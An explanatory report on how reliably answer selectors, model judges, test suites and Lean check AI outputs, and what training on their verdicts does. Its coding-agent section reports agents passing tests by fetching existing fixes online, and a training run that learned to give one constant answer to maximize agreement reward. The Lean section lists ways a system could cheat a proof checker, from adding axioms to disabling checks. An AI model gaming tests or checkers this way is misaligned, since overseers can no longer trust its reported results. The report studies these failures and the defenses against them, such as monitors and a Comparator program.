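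Checking can still help a weaker model catch up. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, and 2.5 points less accurate afterward. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a weak model can't match one that is sufficiently stronger. The two Gemma models were fairly close to begin with, and GPT-4o was better at catching the smaller one's mistakes. GPT-4o was little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at judging a strong model's answers, because both missed many of the errors.

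### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

The programming results appear to conflict. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs are less likely to be wrong when they come from strong models. Iyengar analyzed their released programs and found that the tests accept a larger share of the wrong programs when those come from strong models. HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early chatbot, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

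Iyengar presents this result as a replication, but the two papers define "false positive rate" differently. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which rises.

Both can happen at once. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer. It also accepts 10% of the wrong answers from a weak model that is right 30% of the time, and 30% of the wrong answers from a strong model that is right 80% of the time. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers from each model.

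| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all accepted | 300 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 700 | 200 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70 | 60 |
| Precision | 81% | 93% |

The checker is three times as likely to accept a wrong answer from the strong model as one from the weak model, but the strong model gives far fewer wrong answers. The strong model's precision would fall below the weak model's only if the checker accepted more than 93% of its wrong answers.

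The strong model loses this advantage if people use it for harder problems. If it is right only 30% of the time on those problems and the checker still accepts 30% of its mistakes, precision drops to 59%. A checker that was good enough for an older model may therefore be inadequate for a newer, more capable one doing harder work.

Recalibrating reward models can help. Iyengar tested 19 of them on answers to MATH-500 problems. With a fixed threshold, 16 accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the number fell to 9, about what chance would produce. The reward models had been giving the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong. Test suites that only pass or fail a program can't be recalibrated this way because they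 have no threshold to adjust.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Model judges were too lenient in several measurements. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, cites a model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Approval from such a judge multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 2.5, which would raise a 50% chance to 71%. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, the three best judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers.

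Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges. The average judge accepted about half of the answers, so if the judges' errors had been independent, only about 15% of the answers would have been accepted by six or more.

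Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap in a panel of ten judges. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. They estimate that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. This agrees with a standard formula for the average of k measurements whose errors have correlation ρ:

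effective number = k / (1 + (k - 1)ρ)

As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, about 4.8 here, so even a hundred such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found that the overlap was stronger still among accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes, which would correspond to a correlation of 0.44.

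Shared errors can also mislead people who use judges to compare AI systems. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better when they treated the judges as independent but not when they allowed for shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate which errors the judges share.

Those examples need to resemble the task. Iyengar found that choosing the answer with the highest combined score from Weaver gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for model judges. On GPQA, Weaver did worse than a single judge, with about 43% accuracy compared with 46–49%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported a much higher 72% for Weaver on GPQA Diamond, although they used a different set of questions and a newer Llama model.

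### Grading proofs

Checking a written proof means checking the whole argument, and translating research mathematics into Lean can take experts months. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested how well model judges can check written proofs. They used three collections of language models' proofs for olympiad-level problems, all graded by human experts. In two collections, only a proof with full marks counted as correct.

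Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each judge accepts flawed proofs at the same rate as it rejects correct ones, the weaker judge accepts 23% of flawed proofs and the stronger judge 12%. If only one proof in ten were correct, a proof that the weaker judge accepted would be correct 27% of the time, and one that the stronger judge accepted 44% of the time.

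The smaller models fell behind mainly because they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the frontier models did. The two groups rejected correct proofs at nearly the same rate. Sometimes a small model repeated a faulty step and endorsed it. In other cases it filled in a missing argument itself and accepted the proof as if the argument had been there.

The judge's instructions could matter more than the choice of model. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points, because the model then rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues had an AI coding agent search for better prompts. The twelve it produced together caught nearly all of 140 known errors, while the strictest prompt caught only 108 by itself. Another prompt told the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial, which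 made use of the models' tendency to fill gaps.

These prompts were too harsh to use alone, since some led the model to reject up to 37% of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore built a panel of twelve calls to the same model, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. On one collection, the panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than the frontier models scored without a panel. Asking one model to look for different kinds of error may therefore be an easy way to get some of the variety that panels of different models often lack.

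In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each proof as a series of blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model then checked the blocks one at a time, taking as given the results that each block relied on. In one olympiad proof, a lemma showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly treated the lemma as showing that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, and the block check caught the error.

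Barkallah and colleagues built one of their tests from First Proof, a contest in which AI systems attempted research-level problems. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that two or three referees reviewed each question and gave one of four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected. The resulting benchmark has 16 proofs with 24 errors marked by experts. Another benchmark has 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected.

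Block-by-block checking gave fewer false alarms than an ordinary model judge when both found the same share of errors. This held on both benchmarks and on 200 proofs from an existing collection of competition problems. Both methods could find about 90% of the errors in the competition proofs. In the papers, which are longer and harder, the block method also found considerably more errors.

To find more errors, Barkallah and colleagues repeated the whole process and rejected a proof if any run found a problem, but this also produced more false alarms. Some of the apparent false alarms in the papers may be real errors, because the benchmark marks only errors that their authors disclosed. The First Proof benchmark is too small to give a precise error rate for research mathematics.

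### When the answer key is wrong

All of these error rates depend on accurate labels, and even expert answer keys contain many mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision, besides fixing errors in the first three tiers, corrected 12 of the 50 hardest problems and removed seven. Across all four tiers, the revision addressed errors in 42% of problems.

A grader can also mark a correct answer wrong when the key is right. Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review answers that six physics benchmarks had counted as wrong (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026). On three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and examinations, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. In one of the other cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the key gave √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program compared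 their written forms and gave no credit.

Corrected scores were much higher, but some of the increases are hard to interpret. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of an exam for AI systems called Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7% as the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had marked every attempt by this model wrong. Dropping 86 questions on which the model scored zero would by itself raise its accuracy to 82%. Dropping them is fair if they were faulty, but this kind of review can't find faulty questions that the model got credit for. CMT-Benchmark, on the physics of condensed matter, allows a better comparison because Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of its 50 questions, repairing 29 of them. Accuracy there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

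Models can also be right when the experts who wrote the answer key are wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, but Chandra and colleagues initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong. After consulting the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

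Such cases will be common wherever a model is more accurate than the key. Suppose that the key is wrong on 5% of problems and the model on 2%, and that their mistakes are unrelated and never give the same answer. The two would disagree on about 7% of problems, and the key would be wrong in about 70% of those disagreements.

Faulty answer keys may also partly explain why judges seem to miss so many of strong models' mistakes. Suppose a perfect judge is scored against a key that marks 5% of correct answers as wrong. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, the key marks 145 as wrong: the 100 real mistakes and 45 correct answers. The judge accepts those 45, so its measured false positive rate is 45/145, or 31%. For a model that is right 30% of the time, the rate would be 2%.

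Faulty answer keys could have affected the results from Zhou and colleagues. They used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and a problem with a faulty key would nearly always meet that condition. Their examples include real mistakes that judges accepted, so faulty keys are not the whole explanation. Measuring their effect would require rechecking a sample of the strong models' "wrong" answers by hand.

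## Training experiments in which a model learns from selected answers

Developers use the same votes, test suites and judges to train models. They sample several answers to each question, use a selector to pick some, train the model to give more answers like those, and repeat with the updated model. In rejection sampling, the simplest version, developers discard the rejected answers and train the model to imitate the accepted ones. Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected answers, making the model less likely to repeat them.

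Repetition can turn a selector's rare error into a habit of the model. Suppose training works perfectly, so that after each round the model gives answers in the same proportions as they appeared among the accepted ones. If an answer starts with probability q and the selector accepts it with probability a, its probability after t rounds is proportional to

q × a^t

The kind of answer with the highest acceptance rate therefore eventually makes up nearly all of the model's output, however rare it was at the start. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, and the selector accepts each of these with probability 90%. Another 69% are wrong in ordinary ways, and the selector accepts each of these with probability 20%. The last 1% are wrong in a way that the selector always accepts.

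| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 30 | 65 | 95 | 91 | 78 | 13 |

The wrong answer grows from 1% of the model's answers at the start to 87% by round 50. Drawing fewer samples can prevent a similar decline in accuracy in best-of-n, but it can't undo the decline caused by training.

### What a model gains from judging its own answers

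Song and colleagues studied this loop in 2024, using each model as its own judge. They measured the verification advantage before training, because training can raise scores for other reasons. Two of their models gained more from the first round than the filtering could explain, because they had also learned to write answers in the format the grader expected.

For each question, the model wrote 128 answers and judged each one once. In one method, the score was the probability that the model gave to the label "Correct". In another, the model reasoned about the answer and then rated it from 1 to 10. Song's group also calculated a relative advantage, which divides the gain in accuracy on each question by the room for improvement:

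relative advantage = (accuracy of kept answers - accuracy of all answers) / (1 - accuracy of all answers)

A rise from 40% to 55%, for example, is a relative advantage of 25%. With the 1-to-10 ratings, the relative advantage on mathematics problems grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The plain advantage showed no such trend. The smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, even though they solved some of the problems.

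On trivia questions, even large models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and judging added less than one percentage point. On four-by-four sudokus, only the largest models benefited. Judging raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 9% to 26%, but models a tenth of that size or smaller gained nothing. Checking a sudoku takes few steps, but a model still has to carry them out correctly. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen examples of mathematical checking during pretraining, but not of sudoku checking.

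When they repeated the loop on grade-school mathematics, the advantage fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of all sizes. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that once a model would accept nearly all of its own answers, judging them again changes little. After those rounds, the model's accuracy on a single attempt had risen, but the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts had fallen, possibly because it had been rejecting rare correct answers.

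### Recognizing a fact before being able to state it

Song's group explained the trivia result by saying that a model has either learned a fact or hasn't, so judging adds little. Davidson and colleagues showed that there is a stage in between. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models, two sizes from each of four families, on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to state the facts, to confirm them and to reject false versions.

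The models learned to verify the facts earlier in training than they learned to state them. For a while, a model could often confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure but almost never name it when asked. More training usually closed this gap, but never for the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss did not reveal the gap, because it could fall smoothly throughout.

In the second phase, Davidson's group continued training the models on unrelated real facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off much higher, especially in larger models.

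In the third phase, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models switched to stating the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was wrong. A model in this state would be a poor grader because it would approve outdated answers.

These results are compatible with the lack of any advantage on trivia, because Song's group had models judge only their own answers. A model that recognizes the right name but never produces it has no correct answer to select.

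Davidson and colleagues could not control what frontier models had seen in training, so they asked about events that get different amounts of written coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, NBA basketball scores and lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could neither state nor verify the most obscure results. They could verify but not state results with more coverage, and could do both when there was more coverage still. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. These rates imply that, given one right score and one wrong one, the model will accept only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2% of the time. Letting the models reason for longer did not close the gap.

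Both models also showed a slight sign of the double acceptance. When asked which song held a given place in the American singles chart, they were worse at rejecting the song that held it a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. This may be the same effect, but neighboring weeks may simply be easy to confuse.

### Training on the majority answer

A vote among a model's own answers can also serve as the grader. Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by sampling 32 responses to each problem and rewarding those that matched the most common answer. Accuracy on new competition problems roughly doubled, and early in training it rose as fast as with rewards based on the true answers.

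This works because the vote gives the same rewards as an answer key whenever the most common answer is right. The model then learns to give in one attempt what it could previously give only by voting. When the most common answer is wrong, training pushes the model the wrong way. The size of the push depends on the advantage, which in the simplest version is

advantage = reward - average reward for that problem

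In the rearrangement problem from the first section, twelve of the sixteen responses gave the wrong answer, 1. The average reward is 0.75, so each wrong response has an advantage of +0.25 and each correct response has an advantage of -0.75. If training continues until all sixteen responses are 1, agreement rises from 75% to 100% and accuracy falls from 25% to zero.

Training on one problem also changes how the model answers others. Without this effect, accuracy would approach the share of problems on which the most common answer was right at the start, and stay there. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about three quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. At the same time, the reward jumped and the model began to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final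 answer to every problem. The reward depends only on whether responses match each other, so a model that answers "1" to everything earns the maximum.

The collapse did not happen when Shafayat's group trained on only the 30 problems of one AIME contest. For nearly every problem, the model settled on a single answer, and its final accuracy was slightly above that of an ordinary vote. The group suspects that on such a small set, the responses to each problem come to agree before the model learns the shortcut. Once all the responses agree, every advantage is zero and learning stops.

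On the larger set, stopping early worked well, and labels for 1% of the problems were enough to tell when to stop. Another remedy was to take the vote once, with the original model, and keep those answers as a fixed key. Giving the same answer to every problem then brings almost no reward, although the model still learns the errors in the key. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the third of the problems with the highest initial agreement. The model did not collapse in three passes through them, and it became about as accurate as one trained on the whole set with true answers. That remedy works only if agreement is a good sign of correctness, which it was not on the graduate-level science questions described earlier.

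### Whether reinforcement learning produces new solutions

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a response earns a reward if its final answer matches the answer key or its program passes the tests. With a reliable key, a wrong answer earns nothing even if several responses agree on it. This training greatly improves accuracy on a single attempt. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns to solve new problems or only becomes more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

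Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared coverage before and after training. The table shows their results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others from the same source.

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
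|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while coverage fell by 3 points on those problems and by 5 points on the new ones. The original model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a set of about fifty programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved.

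In this respect training acts as a selector, since it turns answers that the model gives occasionally into answers it gives on the first try. But it leaves most of the possible improvement unachieved. Yue's group tried six training algorithms, and with each one the trained model's accuracy with one attempt on new problems was more than 40 points below the original model's coverage with 256 attempts.

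One reason for the lack of new solutions lies in how the rewards work. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to each problem and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a share p of the group is correct, then

advantage of a correct response = √((1 - p)/p)

When one response in a group of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.6 and each wrong one gets -0.4. A rare success therefore has a large effect on training, but only if it appears in the group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that when every response fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight has no correct response 92% of the time. With 256 attempts, the same model has a 92% chance of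 solving the problem at least once, so the problem counts towards coverage but rarely contributes to training.

Training on other problems can make such rare successes even rarer. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 80% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average accuracy across the two rises from 11% to 40%, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise traces the lost coverage to problems that the original model solves unreliably but can solve with repeated attempts.

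The main objection in 2025 was that coverage gives credit for correct answers reached by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* therefore compares models using CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if it is correct and a model judge accepts the reasoning. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model scored higher after training than before at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

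The paper also explains how a grader that checks only final answers can reward good reasoning. Suppose 40% of responses reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use flawed reasoning and reach it 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.54, so sound responses earn 0.36 more than average and flawed ones 0.24 less. Training should then make sound reasoning more common. But this argument concerns averages, so coverage could still fall on problems where success is rare.

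Luck probably explains only part of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. They also read the original model's correct responses to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one of these responses had sound reasoning. On the hardest AIME problems, the same was true for five of six, compared with four of six for the trained model. These samples are small, but the judge in the other study also has weaknesses. It assessed whether the reasoning was complete as well as accurate, so it may have rejected valid solutions that skipped steps.

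Cai and colleagues accept that ordinary training adds little coverage, and they try to supply the training signal it lacks. They looked for problems that a model could barely solve, or just failed to solve, in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to twenty of these, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the process twice. Across five models, coverage at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that coverage can grow with a little help, but the help included the teacher model's solutions. Yue's group had already found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions raised its coverage.

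A newer experiment suggests that coverage after training doesn't fully measure what the model has learned. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 AIME problems to compare a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised accuracy from 10% to 20% with one attempt, but with 256 attempts both versions solved about 61% of the problems. They then had the two versions write each response together. The original model chose each token unless the two versions disagreed about which token was most probable, in which case the trained version chose.

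The trained version supplied only about 4% of the tokens. Accuracy with one attempt was still 19%, and coverage at 256 attempts rose to 67.5%. That is 6 points more than the trained version managed alone, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0. The lead over the original model was almost as large, but its interval just included zero. Alternating between whole responses from the two versions gave coverage of only 61.5%. So most of the improvement in accuracy came from a small number of token choices, and it was possible to keep that improvement without losing variety. The method takes a lot of compute because both models have to run at every step.

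Some of those decisions were about when to check. In one response, the model had added 404 and 405 to get 809. The trained version inserted the word "Wait", and the response continued with a check for double counting. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10% to 4.5%, so the word alone does not help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may improve the model's ability to tell when its reasoning has gone wrong, in which case it is partly learning a form of recognition.

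These experiments support the claim by Yue and colleagues that ordinary reinforcement learning on small and medium-sized models mostly increases the frequency of answers the models could already produce. They do not show what much longer training does to much larger models, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually raise coverage.

### Coding agents that outgrow their graders

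A test suite can also become less reliable as a model learns what will pass. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes this problem in the training of Alibaba's coding agents. The agents worked on real software and earned a reward if their final code passed the tests. Some passed by taking shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online. In one set of training attempts, agents retrieved a ready-made solution in only 4% of cases, but 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. A reward based on the tests alone would encourage agents to take such shortcuts more often.

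The team therefore added a monitor that examined each agent's commands, network use and edits, and lowered the reward for suspicious behavior. The table compares training with and without the monitor. The figures are average percentages of attempts on three versions of SWE-bench, and each total is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.2 | 60.5 |
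| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| Total that passed the tests | 68.8 | 61.1 |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model on the left. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the team used the same monitor in training and to measure the result, so any shortcut it missed counts as an honest solution. To catch more shortcuts, the team had another agent regularly review samples of the attempts, and added any new shortcuts it found to the monitor's list.

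Tasks that a model never solved were also much more likely than others to have unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions. Some of the model's apparent limits were faults in the grading, as with the errors in FrontierMath.

The Qwen Team had similar trouble with model judges. When a judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer code. A judge that clicked through the page in a real browser avoided this, and training with it gave better results. For whole software projects, the team asked an agent to pick the best of up to four versions. The agent picked the version that scored highest on the project's own tests 57.9% of the time, and three revisions of its instructions raised this to 67.4%. One of those revisions stopped the agent from repairing the code before grading it. Adding more rules after that lowered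 the figure to 59.6%.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed grader stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding their graders. Its experiments are good evidence of this for software, where instructions and tests never capture everything the user wants. The conclusion does not extend to formal proof, where Lean checks a strong model's proofs as reliably as a weak model's, provided the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

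## The record of research mathematics in 2026

In research mathematics, the same models write some proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which somebody has to read, and others in Lean, where a computer can check every step. The results from 2026 show how much of the work of selecting proofs a near-perfect checker takes over and how much it leaves to people.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems without a proof checker

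Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that tracks which ones are solved. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind gave Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, all 700 problems then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in prose and uses a model judge to filter them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports how many answers remained after each stage.

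| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own filter | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |

The filter's precision was 31.5%, or 6.5% if a correct answer must also address the question Erdős intended. Its true positive rate is unknown because the team didn't have enough experts to read the output on the other 488 problems.

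Fifty answers were valid proofs of something other than the intended problem, so even a judge that caught every error in reasoning would have passed them. Some problems contained a copying error from the website, or a mistake in Erdős's own papers, that made them too easy. More often, Aletheia had not been given the website's conventions and used a different legitimate meaning of a technical term. Many of these readings made the problem trivial.

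The slowest part of the work was finding out whether an answer addressed the intended problem and whether somebody had already published it. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The other five solutions seemed to be new, though the team had counted nine before searching more thoroughly. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five would merit a research paper by itself. They also think people had probably found these solutions years ago and not bothered to publish them.

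### The price of reading a proof

First Proof, the contest on research-level problems, avoids part of this difficulty by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so the referees know that a solution exists and what one looks like.

In February 2026, the organizers published the first batch of ten problems and let anyone try them for a week. They had also tried the problems on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, and two held up under expert review. Harvard FAS reports that the organizers found some of the outside submissions nearly impossible to vet.

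Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the second batch themselves and describe how they graded it in *First Proof Second Batch*. Four systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems. Thirty experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Referees were to treat an error as minor if a competent mathematician could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the fix. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was flawless or needed only minor revisions.

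The referees often found that a solution explained the routine steps in great detail but gave little detail on the hardest one. Some solutions described the difficult step as a "standard argument", and others cited papers that didn't contain the result. One solution to a probability problem depended on two lemmas attributed to the literature. Neither lemma seemed to be in the cited papers, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas. Errors like these take a long time to find because the reader has to look up the citations as well as follow the argument.

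In the third batch, in October 2026, wrong solutions could score less than a blank. First Proof (2026) introduced this rule to encourage systems to give no answer rather than an incorrect one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that scores for correctness ran from -1 to 1, a blank scored 0, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. The last column of the table simplifies this by giving 1 point for each correct solution and -1 for each of the others.

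| System | Solutions submitted | Correct | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls several models | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| MerLean, an academic system | 10 | 4 | -2 |
| Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | -10 |

Suppose a system believes that its solution has a probability q of being correct. With the simplified scoring, submitting it earns q - (1 - q) on average, which is positive only if q is above 50%. If a wrong solution cost w points instead of one, the system should submit only if

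q > w/(1 + w)

which is 80% for a penalty of four points. With a penalty of one point, the 200 graded answers in the Erdős study would have scored -74, or -174 if they also had to address the intended question.

Siege was the only system that left problems blank. Three of its five submissions were correct, compared with seven of ten for GPT-6 Astra, so its submissions were no more reliable, though the samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. Other systems solved all five problems Siege skipped. Still, skipping them saved the referees from reading five more solutions, and it raised Siege's score if most of its solutions would have been wrong.

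Grading the solutions was far more expensive than generating them. Thirty reviewers met for two days to grade 45 solutions, or about 1.3 expert-days per solution. GPT-6 Astra produced its ten solutions for $36 in total, while ProofCouncil cost $1,888, or $189 per solution. Model judges could do some of the reading, but the tests of proof graders showed that they still accept a noticeable share of flawed proofs.

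### What Lean checks

A proof in Lean can use high-level commands, such as one that simplifies an equation, which Lean expands into a complete derivation. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. The check is the same regardless of the proof's length or author.

An AI system under pressure to succeed might try to get around Lean's kernel. It could add the desired result as an axiom, prove a theorem that merely resembles the target, or change a definition so that the target becomes trivial. It could also leave a placeholder that makes Lean accept a step without proof, or switch off the kernel's check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) guards against this with a program called Comparator, which holds a trusted copy of the statement and accepts a submission only if the theorem and every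 definition it depends on are identical to that copy. Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again on a separate, isolated system.

They used it to test five models on the 68 open conjectures in their benchmark. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, proving one conjecture and disproving the other. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Bloom had picked conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, so these two results are much more substantial than the five from the Erdős study.

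In less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets, the same model solved three more problems. One dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The model disproved this by showing that the largest number can fall below any fixed fraction of 2^n.

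Success in these attempts was also uneven. The model solved one conjecture in six of six attempts and another in four of four. It solved the 1931 problem in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and solved none. With Lean checking the proofs, extra attempts can't lower accuracy, but they become expensive once the easier problems are solved. The benchmark run cost about $10,000 per solved conjecture, and all the attempts together cost about $44,000 per solved conjecture.

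Requiring a Lean proof can also hide some of a model's ability. A model may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it, often because the argument uses standard results missing from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

Some problems can be checked without Lean. If the answer is a graph or a polynomial with certain properties, a short program can test it. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems call for a proof of a general statement, which such a program can't check. The programs are also hard to write. In July 2026, the organizers of another benchmark of open problems removed two problems because the programs for checking them could not reliably recognize correct solutions. And if no object with the required properties exists, every attempt fails,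 whereas in Lean a model can prove the conjecture false.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude produced the year's largest Lean proof, a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Reading it at a thousand lines an hour, eight hours a day, would take almost six years. Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). A 76,000-line version followed within a week. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed both versions.

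It probably helped that mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says. Mathlib has contained a short formal statement of it for years, so reviewers could compare the theorem with a public reference.

### Whether the formal statement asks the right question

Most conjectures have no formal statement that the community has examined. Someone has to write one, and it is easy to get slightly wrong. In Lean, for example, 2 - 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers, so a formula copied from a paper can change meaning.

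Even careful projects make such mistakes. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The intended theorem says that the density of any packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, with the same constant c for every packing. A later reader noticed that the version proved allowed c to depend on the packing. The two versions differ only in the order of "there is a constant" and "for every packing", and both are well-formed formal statements.

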